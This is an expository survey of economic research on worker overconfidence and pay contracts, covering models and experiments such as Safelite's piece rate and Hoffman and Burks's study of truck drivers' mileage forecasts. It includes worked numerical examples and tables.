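In effect, the employer and the recruit are betting on the recruit's success. A recruit who puts their chance at 0.7 would give up 7 after a failure in return for 3 more after a success, because 0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3. The employer, who puts the chance at 0.5, expects to save 3.5 and pay out 1.5, so each swap raises its expected profit by 2. Starting from a fixed wage of 50, about seven swaps cut pay after a failure to zero and raise pay after a success to 71.4.

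If workers could owe money after a failure, the employer would keep making swaps. After 25 swaps, the recruit would receive 125 for success and owe 125 for failure. The employer would then pay nothing on average and would still want another swap. Sautmann (2011), in *Contracts for Agents with Biased Beliefs*, notes that in such cases there may be no best contract for the employer unless something else limits the bet. A legal or practical floor on pay would limit it, as would the worker's dislike of risk, because each swap makes their income less certain.

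With an underconfident recruit, the employer would like to make the opposite bet by paying more for failure than for success. It can do that only if it can see how hard the recruit works, since otherwise the recruit has a reason to fail.

### Slight and significant overconfidence

For workers who dislike risk, the size of the bonus depends on how overconfident they are. Suppose that doubling a worker's pay is worth the same to them however much they earn, and that working hard is as unpleasant as a 16% pay cut. Hard work raises the true chance of success from 0.25 to 0.5. A worker who knows these odds will work hard only if success pays at least twice as much as failure.

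The table shows the cheapest contract that gets each worker to sign and work hard when the alternative is a guaranteed 50. The last column gives the guaranteed wage, with no hard work, that would actually be as good for the worker as the contract.

| Chance of success the worker believes in, slacking and working hard | Pay for success | Pay for failure | Employer's average cost | Real worth to the worker |
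|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.50 (correct) | 84 | 42 | 63 | 50 |
| 0.25 and 0.55 | 77 | 43 | 60 | 49 |
| 0.25 and 0.70 | 77 | 33 | 55 | 42 |
| 0.35 and 0.55 | 88 | 37 | 62 | 48 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 130 | 23 | 76 | 46 |

The worker in the second row is slightly overconfident. They think hard work matters more than it does, so a smaller reward for success is enough to motivate them. The employer narrows the gap in pay between success and failure as far as the effort constraint allows, so the worker bears less risk.

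The worker in the third row is significantly overconfident. The effort constraint would let the employer pay only 1.5 times as much for success as for failure, but it pays 2.3 times as much because the worker is so keen to bet. De la Rosa calls this the wager effect. It takes over when

[b_h / (1 − b_h)] × [u′(w) / u′(f)] > p_h / (1 − p_h),

where u′ is the value of a little extra pay and w and f are the payments that just satisfy both constraints. At that point the employer gains more by enlarging the bet than it has to pay the worker for the extra risk. If b_s stays at 0.25, the switch comes when b_h is about 0.62. As b_h rises from 0.5, the ratio of the two payments therefore falls from 2 to 1.6 and then rises again.

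The workers in the last two rows overrate their chances but underrate what hard work adds. De la Rosa's example is someone who thinks they have the "Midas touch" and that a project will succeed because they are part of it. In the fourth row, the employer still gains slightly, because the worker's readiness to sign outweighs the larger reward they need. In the last row, the employer has to pay nearly six times as much for success as for failure. It then pays more than it would pay a realistic worker, and the worker bears so much risk that they are worse off too.

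De la Rosa suggests that slight overconfidence could explain why small bonuses sometimes work surprisingly well. In 1995, Continental Airlines offered every hourly employee $65 for each month in which the airline ranked among the top five for punctuality, and punctuality improved notably. But Marc Knez and Duncan Simester, who studied the scheme, attributed its success to employees monitoring one another, and nobody measured what the employees believed about their own efforts.

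The prediction of smaller bonuses is also less certain when workers can choose any level of effort. The employer then asks an overconfident worker for more effort, which may require a larger bonus even if the overconfidence is slight.

Workers can also misjudge their colleagues. Suppose two workers each succeed half the time, but one thinks the other succeeds only 30% of the time. A bonus for succeeding when the colleague fails pays out with probability 0.25, but this worker thinks the probability is 0.35. This worker would therefore accept a bonus of 143, which is worth 35.7 on average, instead of an alternative that pays 50. Santos-Pinto shows that such mistakes make pay based on relative performance more attractive to employers.

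Overconfidence can also help a team. Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa describe a model by Simon Gervais and Itay Goldstein in which an overconfident member works harder and so makes the other member's effort more productive. If the overconfidence is not too great, the firm and both workers gain.

### An experiment with quiz scores

Sautmann tested whether employers exploit such mistakes. In five sessions, 92 people, mostly New York University undergraduates, took a ten-question trivia quiz and guessed their scores. In each session, the quarter who overrated themselves most became one group of workers, and the quarter who underrated themselves most became another. The first group scored 4.3 on average and guessed 5.7, while the second scored 6.4 and guessed 4.1. Everyone else became an employer and dealt with one of the two groups.

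In each round, an employer offered a worker one wage for a high result and another for a low one, and three draws decided the results. The worker could refuse and receive 100 points. A worker who accepted could invest 20 points, the experiment's version of effort, to raise the chance of a high result in each draw by 30 percentage points. Employers saw the scores and guesses of all the workers in their group, but didn't know which worker they were facing.

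In half the rounds, the worker's quiz score also affected the chance of a high result. In the other half, the computer replaced the score with an assigned number, and everyone in the group saw all the numbers. Workers' opinions of their own quiz scores could therefore matter only in the quiz rounds. Sautmann compared each group's quiz rounds with its other rounds, which let her account for the underconfident workers being more able.

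Workers learned about their scores from their results, so Sautmann concentrated on the earlier rounds of each kind. Overconfidence lowered the average pay offered by 20.6 points, or about 16%, relative to underconfidence, and the average pay accepted by 24.9 points. Employers' expected profit was 23.7 points higher with overconfident workers than with underconfident ones, again after allowing for the other rounds. Over all rounds, the difference in profit was only 8.9 points and was not statistically significant.

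Most employers changed the level of pay but not the gap between the two wages. Sautmann estimated that, given how workers behaved, the most profitable contract paid the overconfident group 90 for a high result and nothing for a low one, and paid the underconfident group 18 for a high result and 50 for a low one. Only six of the 46 employers ever offered less for a high result than for a low one. The three most profitable employers in each group adjusted the gap in the predicted direction, but with so few people this is weak evidence.

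Employers may have thought it unfair to penalize good results, or expected workers to refuse such offers. They may also have worried that an unusual offer would reveal what they knew about the scores, as in Fang and Moscarini's model.

The experiment tests the participation effect but not the incentive effect, because investing added the same 30 points whatever the worker's score. Overestimating their ability therefore couldn't lead workers to overestimate the return to effort.

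### When employers compete for the worker

If several employers want the same worker, competition raises average pay until it equals what the worker produces. The employer can no longer keep the gain from the worker's mistake, so the contract's risk is what matters to the worker.

Suppose the workers in the first three rows of the table produce 70 on average when they work hard. When employers compete, the realistic worker's contract is worth 55.5 to them, by the same measure as before. The slightly overconfident worker's contract is worth 56.5, because a smaller bonus is enough to motivate them and more of their pay is safe. The significantly overconfident worker's contract is worth 53.9, because employers have to offer the large gamble this worker wants. In this example, workers gain from overconfidence as long as they put their chance of success below two thirds. With a single employer,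 overconfidence never helps them.

Competing employers give overconfident workers what they want, even when that is wasteful. In the second chapter of a dissertation on overconfidence, Downs shows that a single employer can be more efficient than competing employers if workers also have private information about their ability.

In Downs's model, output is ability plus effort, and the worker receives a rate for each unit of output and a fixed amount, which can be negative. Suppose each unit is worth 10 to the employer. Given their cost of effort, workers supply as many units of it as the rate they receive, so a rate of 10 is efficient. Able workers produce one unit more than less able ones, and all workers think they produce four units more than they do. Workers know which group they belong to, but employers don't.

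If employers could tell the groups apart, they would pay each a rate of 14, with or without competition. Workers expect to be paid for four units they won't produce, so they accept too large a cut in fixed pay in exchange for a higher rate.

When employers can't tell able workers from less able ones, the able workers may choose the contract meant for the less able. Employers prevent this by lowering the rate in that contract. Competing employers lower it only as far as they must, to 12, because if one went lower, a rival would attract its less able workers. An employer with no competitors lowers it further, to reduce the information rent it leaves to able workers. If a quarter of workers are less able, it sets the rate at 11, which is closer to the efficient 10.

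The gain is small. Able workers still get a rate of 14 in both markets, and the average waste per worker falls only from 6.5 to about 6.1. In this example, Downs's proof applies when between a fifth and a third of workers are less able. If fewer than a fifth were, the single employer would push the rate below 10.

Workers are still much better off with competition, because they keep everything they produce. A less able worker who signs with the single employer expects to do as well as they would in their best alternative. They end up 44 worse off because they counted on four extra units at 11 each.

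### Failures that make a worker cheaper

Fahn and Klein (2023), in *Non-Common Priors, Incentives, and Promotions*, show that an employer's gain from a worker's overconfidence can grow even as the worker learns rationally from every result.

Suppose talented workers succeed in half of all periods and untalented ones never do. Working costs the worker 10 a period, and the employer can see whether they work, so it could pay them 10 for working. However, because the worker thinks their chance of being talented is 0.8 and the employer thinks it is 0.5, the employer does better by paying only for success.

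| Failures so far | Worker's belief | Employer's belief | Bonus the worker accepts | Employer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 25 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 30 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 40 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 60 | 3.33 |

After each failure, the worker becomes less confident and asks for a larger bonus, but the employer thinks it is even less likely to have to pay. The expected cost depends on the ratio of the employer's belief in the worker's talent to the worker's own, and this ratio keeps falling even as both beliefs approach zero. The first success proves that the worker is talented, and from then on the worker costs the full 10 a period.

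In this example, if a success brings the employer less than 15 in extra profit, its expected profit for the period rises with every failure. It may even want to employ the worker only until they succeed. Fahn and Klein suggest that this could help explain the "Peter principle", by which firms promote people for success in their current job rather than suitability for the next one. Once a worker has proved their talent, the employer has less to gain by keeping them in the same job. In a new job that needs a different talent, the worker may be overconfident again.

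In 2019, Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue found such promotions among sales workers. Firms gave sales records so much weight that the managers they promoted were about 30% less effective, judged by their subordinates' sales, than the best available candidates would have been. The pattern was especially strong for confident salespeople who worked alone. This fits the model but doesn't show that their employers were profiting from mistaken beliefs.

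Employers' advantage faded in Sautmann's experiment, where workers had three results to learn from in every round. In Fahn and Klein's model, each failure lowers both sides' estimates of the worker's ability, and a single success reveals it.

### Choosing an employee's beliefs

Employers also delegate decisions to employees, whose confidence affects how they use what they know. Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, asks which beliefs an organisation would want these employees to hold. Overconfidence in this model means overprecision, or trusting one's information more than its accuracy justifies. It does not involve overrating one's ability.

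Suppose a manager sets a subordinate's reward after seeing a signal of the subordinate's performance that is right 80% of the time. Good and bad performance are equally common. The chief executive wants to give 10 for good performance and nothing for bad. The manager would also give 10 for good performance, but would give 2 for bad because they are reluctant to punish.

A manager who correctly judges how accurate the indication is gives 8.4 when it is good and 3.6 when it is bad. The chief executive would have given 8 and 2, so the manager is too generous by 0.4 and 1.6. An overconfident manager, who thinks the indication is right 87.5% of the time, gives 9 and 3, which is too generous by 1 in both cases. The average error is the same, but the chief executive considers an error twice as large to be more than twice as bad, and so prefers the overconfident manager.

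Espitia proves that the organisation wants an employee who judges their information correctly only if that information reveals nothing about how far the two sides' aims differ. Overconfidence helps if the employee would otherwise respond too little to what they learn, and underconfidence helps if they would respond too much. Espitia's example is a safety manager at a nuclear plant who agrees with the director about serious risks but would do too little about small ones. When the best available employee would hardly respond to the information, the organisation may do better to make the decision itself.

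An organisation that chooses its employee's beliefs can also pay the same amount for every decision it expects the employee to make, if its aims and the employee's are not too far apart on average. But Espitia treats choosing beliefs as choosing among candidates, so the organisation has to find out how each candidate interprets evidence before hiring.

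## Whether performance pay attracts the able or the confident

Most employers care more about whether recruits are good at the job than about how they weigh evidence. The usual advice is to tie pay to results so that able people apply. The best-known evidence for this comes from a company that replaces car windscreens.

### Windscreens at Safelite

In 1994 and 1995, the Safelite Glass Corporation, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, switched its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate, paying them for each piece of glass they fitted. Lazear (2000) found in *Performance Pay and Productivity* that output per worker rose by 44% and profits also rose.

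The working version, Lazear (1996), uses monthly records of 3,707 installers over 19 months. The company switched gradually, so most installers worked under both systems and Lazear could compare each person's output before and after. The piece rate averaged $20 per piece of glass. If an installer's piece-rate earnings for the week averaged less than about $11 an hour, the company paid that hourly rate instead, and many installers received this guarantee.

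About half of the increase came from the same people fitting more glass. The rest came mainly from changes in who worked there, although some of it may reflect the order in which the company moved people to the new system. In the working version, the total rise is 36% and the rise for a given worker is 20%, but these are logarithmic figures, equivalent to about 43% and 22%.

The records on departures fit this account. About 3.5% of installers left each month, and the switch raised that rate by 0.7 percentage points overall. But the more an installer produced, the less the switch raised their chance of leaving. At an output of 4.4 pieces a day, which only about one installer in ten exceeded, each additional daily piece lowered the switch's effect on monthly turnover by about 1.4 percentage points.

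The evidence on recruits is weaker. Under the piece rate, people hired after the switch fitted 3.00 pieces a day, compared with 3.17 for those hired before it. Lazear argues that the newcomers were nonetheless abler, because they had less experience and a year on the piece rate was associated with a 36% rise in output. But 36% overstates how much workers learned, since part of the rise comes from slow workers leaving.

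Installers already at Safelite needed to know very little about themselves to sort in this way. They had been doing one countable task for months or years, and they could soon see from their pay whether they gained from the new system. In analyzing departures, Lazear assumes that workers have to try the job for a while to discover their ability. Installers' speed was also still changing, and Shaw and Lazear (2007) later used the company's data in *Tenure and Output* to estimate how quickly they learn. Safelite is therefore good evidence that workers respond to what they have found out about their ability, but it doesn't show that applicants can predict their own.

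The guarantee also meant that a slow recruit who expected to be fast lost little by joining, and that slow installers had no financial reason to leave. Lazear suggests that they may have left because they took the change as a sign of tougher times ahead, or because the company became less tolerant of people who regularly needed the guarantee. His measure of departures doesn't distinguish resignations from dismissals, so the employer may have done some of the sorting itself.

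### Choosing pay in the laboratory

Company records rarely show what workers believed about themselves. Dohmen and Falk (2011), in *Performance Pay and Multi-dimensional Sorting*, therefore ran an experiment in which people multiplied one-digit numbers by two-digit numbers. They first measured each participant's speed, in one trial by giving participants 150 points and deducting 5 for every second they took to solve a single problem. Each participant then chose between fixed pay and one kind of variable pay (a piece rate, a tournament or a share of a team's revenue).

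Output was higher under all three kinds of variable pay than under fixed pay, mainly because faster people chose variable pay. People who disliked risk tended to avoid the piece rate and the tournament. Women chose variable pay less often than men, mostly because of differences in speed and in attitudes to risk. An earlier version, Dohmen and Falk (2006), adds that people who cared about how others fared were less likely to enter tournaments.

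Larkin and Leider (2011) found in *Incentive Schemes, Sorting and Behavioral Biases of Employees* that participants who overestimated their own productivity were more likely to choose the tournament, where pay depended on rank, but not the piece rate or the revenue share. This is encouraging for employers who offer a simple piece rate, but these participants had just practised the task and the computer told them whether each answer was right, so they knew more about their speed than most applicants would. Many of them were also far from the point where the two kinds of pay were equally good, so a moderate error would not have changed their choice. Attitudes to risk, at least, mattered more among people close to that point.

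Larkin and Leider placed everyone close to it. In their main sessions, 179 people multiplied two-digit numbers by one-digit numbers for nine rounds of 150 seconds. They scored a point for each right answer and lost half a point for each wrong one. Each participant's baseline was the better of their first two scores. From the fourth round, 138 participants chose between a linear scheme, which paid $0.30 a point, and a steep scheme, whose rate rose with the score. The computer assigned the other 41 a scheme at random.

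The table shows what the two schemes paid someone with a baseline of 20.

| Score | Linear scheme | Steep scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | $5.10 | $3.40 |
| 20 | $6.00 | $5.00 |
| 22 | $6.60 | $7.70 |
| 26 | $7.80 | $13.00 |

Before each round, participants also predicted their score and earned up to 50 cents for accuracy. In nearly 89% of rounds they chose the scheme that would pay more if their prediction came true, so most of the errors in their choices came from inaccurate beliefs about how they would score.

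Participants were slightly underconfident on average. In rounds four to nine, 56% of their predictions were too low and 38% were too high. The most overconfident participants were 45 percentage points more likely than others to choose the steep scheme when the linear one would have paid more, which cost them about 16% of their pay. The most underconfident were 33 points more likely to choose the linear scheme when the steep one would have paid more, which cost them 14%.

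These figures probably overstate the effect of confidence, because someone who has an unlucky round will appear both to have overestimated their score and to have chosen the wrong scheme. When Larkin and Leider replaced actual scores with each person's trend over the rounds, the 45 points fell to 26 and the 16% loss to 9%. The 33 points fell to 22 and the 14% loss to 7%. The effect is still large, and answers to a separate questionnaire on how people compared themselves with others also predicted mistaken choices of the steep scheme.

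Participants saw their score and pay after every round, yet the link between overestimation and choosing the wrong scheme was as strong in the last three rounds as before. After the sixth round, Larkin and Leider told another 76 people exactly what each scheme would have paid them, but this made no significant difference. People who had overestimated themselves in the first three rounds gained about as much from choosing a scheme as they would have from being assigned one at random.

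People who chose the linear scheme scored about 8% lower than people assigned to it, while those who chose the steep scheme scored about the same as those assigned to it. One participant in six chose the linear scheme every time. On average, these participants scored 2% below their baseline, while the others who had a choice scored 13% above theirs. Those who always chose the linear scheme were also somewhat more likely to be underconfident, though the evidence for this is weak. Larkin and Leider suggest that an employer could keep unmotivated people away by offering only steep pay.

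They also conclude that participants sorted by confidence and not by skill, but the design nearly ruled out sorting by skill. Because the steep scheme started from each person's own baseline, a fast participant had no more reason to choose it than a slow one. An employer who sets the same sales target for everyone would attract some people because they are able and others because they only think they are. The experiment cannot show how many of each there would be.

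When participants could choose between the two schemes, steep pay cost more than linear pay, at $0.38 a point against $0.30. A real employer might set the thresholds less generously. Larkin and Leider describe a software company whose salespeople earned commissions of between 2% and 25%, depending on how much they sold that quarter. Software salespeople surveyed at one company expected, on average, nearly eight times the average commission earned there, though they had no particular reason to answer carefully.

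### When accepting steep pay is a bad sign

If people who are bad at a job are also bad at judging how well they do it, as Kruger and Dunning argue, an applicant's confidence may be a sign of low ability. Baranchuk and Dybvig (2015), in *Screening of possibly incompetent agents*, analyse a model in which low-ability workers are the optimistic ones. In this model, an employer can screen them out by making pay depend less on performance.

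These numbers illustrate the argument and are not from their paper. Suppose able applicants have a 0.6 chance of success and know it. Less able applicants have a 0.2 chance but believe it is 0.8. A rival firm pays 100 for success and nothing for failure, so the able value a job there at 60 and the less able value it at 80.

| Contract | Able expect | Less able expect | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
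| 50, plus 20 for success | 62 | 66 | Only the able |
| Nothing, plus 105 for success | 63 | 84 | Everyone |
| 130 less a fee of 20 for success, and only the fee after failure | 58 | 84 | Only the less able |

The less able expect more than the able from all three contracts. They refuse the first only because the rival's bonus looks even better to them. If their alternative were a fixed wage of 60, they would accept any bonus contract that the able accept, so weak incentives could not keep them out. In this version, the screen works only if overconfident people can get performance pay elsewhere.

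Baranchuk and Dybvig find that the employer's preference reverses when workers are wealthy enough. Suppose success is worth 150 to the employer. An able worker on the first contract brings in 90 on average and costs 62, for a profit of 28. A less able worker brings in 30 on average. If workers cannot lose money, the employer has to match the rival by paying the less able worker 100 for success. That costs 20 on average and leaves a profit of 10, so the employer prefers the able worker.

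But the less able worker thinks failure is unlikely, so he will agree to owe 4 more after a failure in return for 1 more after a success. Each such swap raises the employer's average profit by 3. Once workers can afford to owe more than 24, the less able worker is more profitable to hire. If he had 80 to lose, he would accept a contract that paid him 120 after a success and left him owing 80 after a failure, which would give the employer an average profit of 70. Baranchuk and Dybvig compare this to a vanity press, a publisher that makes its money from authors who pay to be published.

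The model's assumption is stronger than the evidence supports for people in general. Even in Kruger and Dunning's tests, self-ratings rise with measured ability, though only weakly. In Larkin and Leider's experiment, baseline scores did not predict who would overestimate themselves. The assumption could still hold for a shortlist. If employers shortlist people either for ability or for appearing confident, those shortlisted without much ability must have appeared very confident.

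### Informed workers and a worse pool

Steeper performance pay can attract worse applicants even if everyone knows their own ability. *Incentives and Selection* (Castro-Pires and Georgiadis, 2026) shows that whether it does depends on what people could earn elsewhere. In the model, able and less able workers compare the contract with their alternatives, which vary from person to person. The employer then gives applicants a test that the able are more likely to pass, and hires at random from those who pass. A change in pay raises the able share of recruits only if it increases the number of able applicants by a larger percentage than the number of less able ones.

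In the sales job, able workers succeed with probability 0.8 and less able workers with probability 0.4. Suppose there are 600 of each, and each worker's alternative is equally likely to pay any amount between 40 and 100. With a base of 20 and a bonus of 60, able workers expect to earn 68 and less able workers 44, so 280 able and 40 less able workers apply. The last column of the table is based on able workers passing the test 90% of the time and less able workers 30%.

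| Contract | Able applicants | Less able applicants | Able share | Share who pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 20, bonus 60 | 280 | 40 | 88% | 83% |
| Base 20, bonus 80 | 440 | 120 | 79% | 77% |
| Base 30, bonus 60 | 380 | 140 | 73% | 74% |
| Base 10, bonus 80 | 340 | 20 | 94% | 87% |

Raising the bonus to 80 is worth 16 to an able worker and only 8 to a less able one, yet the able share of applicants falls. At first, few of the less able workers found the job worth applying for, so a small improvement triples the number who apply. If the value of workers' alternatives were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the same change would raise the able share from 61% to 62%. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis prove that any small change that helps both types, or hurts both, would lower the able share under some pattern of alternatives.

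The safe course is to make the job better for the able and worse for the less able, as in the last row. This isn't always possible, because steeper pay also means more risk, and able workers who dislike risk may need a higher base to accept it. It can also be unpopular. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis report that Safelite planned to cut its wage floor by 30% but kept the floor for fear of resignations and a union drive.

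Field studies have produced mixed results on whether stronger financial incentives attract better workers. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis cite research that found they did for sales staff and civil servants, but also research in informal labour markets that found no improvement, or even a decline, in the quality of recruits.

An employer can find out which way a change has gone without knowing anything about people's alternatives. In the table, the share who pass the test rises and falls with the able share. If A is the share of applicants who pass, and the able and less able pass with probabilities r_h and r_l, then the able share of recruits is

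[r_h / (r_h − r_l)] × [(A − r_l) / A],

which rises whenever A does. With a bonus of 60, this gives 95%, and with a bonus of 80 it gives 92%. To learn only the direction of the change, the employer doesn't need to know r_h or r_l, and it has the answer before it spends anything on training.

### The pass rate when applicants misjudge themselves

Castro-Pires and Georgiadis assume that workers know their type. What follows extends their reasoning to workers who don't, and they don't derive it themselves.

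The formula doesn't depend on why people applied, so it still holds when some applicants misjudge their ability. It requires only two types of worker, each with a fixed chance of passing, and a test that stays the same. Suppose half of the less able workers believe their chance of success is 0.7 and everyone else is right about theirs.

| Contract | Able applicants | Less able who know it | Less able who believe 0.7 | Able share | Share who pass the test |
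|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 20, bonus 60 | 280 | 20 | 110 | 68% | 71% |
| Base 20, bonus 80 | 440 | 60 | 180 | 65% | 69% |
| Base 10, bonus 80 | 340 | 10 | 130 | 71% | 73% |

The pool is worse than before under every contract, but the pass rate still moves in the same direction as the able share.

Predictions about contracts that the employer hasn't tried are less robust. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis show how to use one small experiment with pay to predict the effect of any other small change. Their method calculates each contract's worth to workers from what they actually produce, which works only if applicants expect to produce that much. By this calculation, moving from the first contract to the last should put off less able people, because their true expected pay falls from 44 to 42. But in the table, their number rises from 130 to 140, because those who overestimate themselves expect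 their pay to rise from 62 to 66.

The pool still improves in this example, but improvement is no longer guaranteed regardless of what workers could earn elsewhere. If many people could earn between 62 and 66 elsewhere, and hardly anyone between 42 and 44 or between 68 and 74, the new contract would attract almost only overconfident people.

The pass rate becomes a misleading measure of applicants' ability if confidence helps people pass. Suppose a steeper contract leaves the number of able applicants at 60, cuts the number of less able applicants who know they are less able from 30 to 15, and raises the number of overconfident, less able applicants from 10 to 35. The able share of applicants falls from 60% to 55%. If able applicants pass a written test 90% of the time and all less able applicants pass it 30% of the time, the pass rate also falls, from 66% to 63%. If the employer instead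 uses an interview that the overconfident pass 80% of the time, and the other pass rates stay the same, the overall pass rate rises from 71% to 79% while the able share of those who pass drops from 76% to 62%.

An employer who wants to use this check should therefore choose a test that doesn't reward confidence, such as a timed sample of the work. Confidence can still affect the result, because people who feel sure of passing may not practise. A contract that attracts more of them could then lower the pass rate even if the applicants are no less able than before.

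## Truck drivers who overpredict their mileage

Recruits who overrate themselves may leave once the pay disappoints them, or blame bad luck and stay. In *Worker overconfidence*, Hoffman and Burks (2020) followed new truck drivers for up to two years and estimated how much the drivers' mistaken beliefs were worth to the firm that trained them.

### A forecast every week

The firm is a leading American long-haul carrier that pays drivers by the mile. Federal law limits drivers to about 60 hours a week, and managers said many work up to the limit. Some drivers still cover far more miles than others, because they are faster, plan better routes or get their trucks unloaded sooner. Mileage also depends on weather, traffic and the loads the firm assigns.

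The study covers 895 people with no trucking experience who trained at one of the firm's schools in late 2005 and 2006. Each week, usually on Tuesday, the researchers asked drivers through their trucks' computers how many paid miles they expected to run in the pay week starting that Sunday. The researchers assured drivers that the firm would never see the answers.

Drivers averaged about 1,900 miles a week, but their forecasts averaged about 2,300. At first they overpredicted by roughly 500 miles, a quarter of average output. After 100 weeks the gap was still between 150 and 200 miles. The gap followed much the same course among drivers who stayed at least 75 weeks, so turnover does not explain it. The store managers overrated their tournament results with similar persistence. Drivers could see their own mileage, but nobody told them their earlier forecasts had been too high.

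Forecasts exceeded actual mileage 65% of the time, though some drivers were accurate on average. The forecasts also helped somewhat to predict who would drive more. Among drivers of similar background, one who forecast 100 more miles than another went on to drive about 15 more. Hoffman and Burks think the true link is stronger, because drivers' answers did not precisely capture what they believed. Even so, an employer who subtracted the average error from every forecast would have only a rough guide to which drivers were better.

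Drivers answered only 28% of the weekly questions, and 38% of drivers never answered any. Adjusting for differences between those who answered and those who didn't barely changed the results, but the adjustment could account only for differences the researchers had recorded.

The drivers might have been reporting the mileage they hoped for, or what they expected if nothing went wrong. To check, Hoffman and Burks ran an experiment with 272 drivers at a second large trucking firm. They randomly chose some to receive up to $10 a week for accurate forecasts, and later offered some drivers up to $50. Neither payment had a significant effect. Given the uncertainty in the estimates, the $10 payment could have lowered forecasts by as much as 131 miles and the $50 payment by as much as 181. Overprediction averaged 250 miles at this firm, so the payments may have removed part of the error, but not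 all of it.

A sincere forecast can be too high for reasons other than ability. A driver may overrate their own endurance or expect too little traffic, and Hoffman and Burks do not try to separate these mistakes. Either one leads the driver to expect higher pay than they will earn.

### Low pay first, higher pay later

The firm provides two to three weeks of training that would cost a driver several thousand dollars at a private school. It recovers the cost of the training only if the driver stays, and annual turnover at similar large carriers often exceeds 100%.

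Salop and Salop (1976), in *Self-Selection and Turnover in the Labor Market*, propose that employers who cannot tell which applicants will leave early offer a low starting wage with later rises. If workers know how likely they are to quit, this will attract those who expect to stay. Carlstrom (1987), in *Turnover Wages and Adverse Selection*, describes the low starting wage as a bond, money that workers put up to distinguish themselves from people who change jobs often.

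Suppose a job lasts two periods and workers can earn 80 a period elsewhere. After the cost of training, a recruit brings in 70 in the first period and 100 in the second. Half the applicants are stayers, who have a 0.9 chance of remaining for the second period. The others are movers, whose chance is 0.3 because they may have to leave for family reasons.

| Pay in each period | Stayer's expected gain | Mover's expected gain | Employer's profit from a stayer | Employer's profit from a mover |
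|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82, then 82 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 4.2 | −6.6 |
| 75, then 90 | 4 | −2 | 4 | −2 |

With level pay, everybody applies and the employer loses an average of 1.2 per recruit. With rising pay, a recruit gives up 5 at first and gains 10 later if they stay, so only those who think their chance of staying is above one half accept. The self-selection constraint holds, and the employer makes 4 per recruit.

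A mover who wrongly puts their chance of staying at 0.8 also accepts. They expect to gain 3 but lose 2 on average, and the employer loses 2 as well.

The outcome can be different when recruits misjudge their later pay. Suppose nobody has to leave for family reasons and second-period pay is 90% of output. Able recruits produce 100 and earn 90, while less able ones produce 80 and earn 72. Less able workers who know their ability turn the job down, because they would give up 5 in the first period and could earn more elsewhere in the second.

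A less able worker who believes they are able expects to gain 5, so they accept. If they discover the truth during the first period, they leave, and they and the employer each lose 5. But if they blame a poor start on bad luck and stay, they lose 13 in total, and the employer makes 3. The employer gains from this mistake only if the worker is slow to notice it.

Carlstrom doubts that differences in how often people like to move can explain actual wages. If they did, frequent movers would earn more than stayers early in their careers, but the evidence suggests the opposite. In Carlstrom's model, workers privately know their general productivity, and the less productive change jobs more often. If productivity varies enough, all workers get the same terms, even though they could post bonds.

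### Penalties for leaving early

The trucking firm had the drivers in the study sign a training contract under which they owed between $3,500 and $4,000 if they left within a year. It didn't ask for the money in advance, and many drivers could hardly have paid it, as their median credit score was 564, compared with 723 for the general population. The firm pursued those who left early but collected only about 30% of what they owed.

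In the two-period example, a penalty above 8 would keep less able recruits in the job even after they learned the truth. It could also deter applicants who expected to leave, as the low starting wage does. Hoffman and Burks (2017) could look for both effects in *Training Contracts, Employee Turnover, and the Returns from Firm-Sponsored General Training* because the firm introduced its contracts at different schools at different times. The one-year contract and a later 18-month version each reduced quitting by about 15%.

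Neither contract appears to have attracted better drivers. The one-year contract's effect on average weekly mileage was somewhere between a 22-mile decrease and a 34-mile increase, and recruits' backgrounds changed little. Hoffman and Burks suggest that people new to long-haul trucking may have no private information about how good they will be at it. If so, they cannot sort themselves by ability, however large the penalty.

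This is weaker evidence against the kind of sorting Salop and Salop describe, because applicants might know how likely they are to quit without knowing how many miles they will drive. But the timing of quits suggests that the penalty mainly affected drivers who had already signed. Under the one-year contract, quitting fell most in the second half of the year and rose just after the penalty expired.

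Among drivers with the same average mileage so far, those who forecast 100 more miles were about 6% less likely to quit in a given week. This does not prove that the higher forecast kept them in the job. At the second firm, Hoffman and Burks told some drivers that truckers tend to overpredict their mileage. This lowered the drivers' forecasts somewhat, but the effect faded too soon to show whether lower forecasts affected quitting.

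### Why the error lasts

Hoffman and Burks adapted Jovanovic's job-matching model to estimate what the drivers' beliefs were worth. In the model, drivers decide each week whether to quit by comparing what they expect from staying with what they could get elsewhere, less any penalty for leaving. Unlike in the standard model, they may expect too much at first and learn too slowly.

As in Holmström's model, a driver's expected mileage is a weighted average of their initial expectation and their results so far. After n weeks, the weight on the results is

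nσ² / (nσ² + s²).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true productivity across drivers, estimated at 292 miles, and s is how much a driver thinks their weekly mileage varies by chance. Chance variation is actually 708 miles, but drivers learn as if it were 1,673. They also start out overestimating their weekly mileage by 674 miles, about a third of true average productivity.

The table uses these estimates to show how much of the initial error remains for a driver of average productivity.

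| Weeks of results | Remaining error | Remaining error if drivers judged chance correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 674 | 674 |
| 20 | 420 | 150 |
| 50 | 270 | 70 |
| 100 | 170 | 40 |

Drivers who overestimate the role of chance will dismiss a run of poor weeks as bad luck. In the model, drivers still overpredict by 170 miles after 100 weeks, which is close to the gap in the actual forecasts. When Hoffman and Burks removed the initial error from the model, it wrongly predicted that average forecasts would rise with experience, and it explained quitting much less well.

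The model also did fairly well on drivers whose data weren't used to estimate it. It predicted that each training contract would reduce quitting by 18 or 19%, not far from the actual 15%. The 18-month contract's penalty for quitting started at about $5,000 and shrank every week, so the model predicted the largest effect early on, but quitting actually fell most after the first year. Drivers may have wanted to complete their contracts, a motive the model leaves out.

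### Profits and welfare with corrected beliefs

Hoffman and Burks then simulated what would happen if drivers started with half as much error, or none, while pay and penalties stayed the same.

| | Estimated beliefs | Half the error removed | All of it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's profit per driver | $4,099 | $2,747 | $1,142 |
| Driver's welfare | $56,856 | $58,461 | $59,448 |
| Still at the firm after 20 weeks | 76% | 59% | 39% |
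| Still at the firm after 60 weeks | 41% | 32% | 24% |

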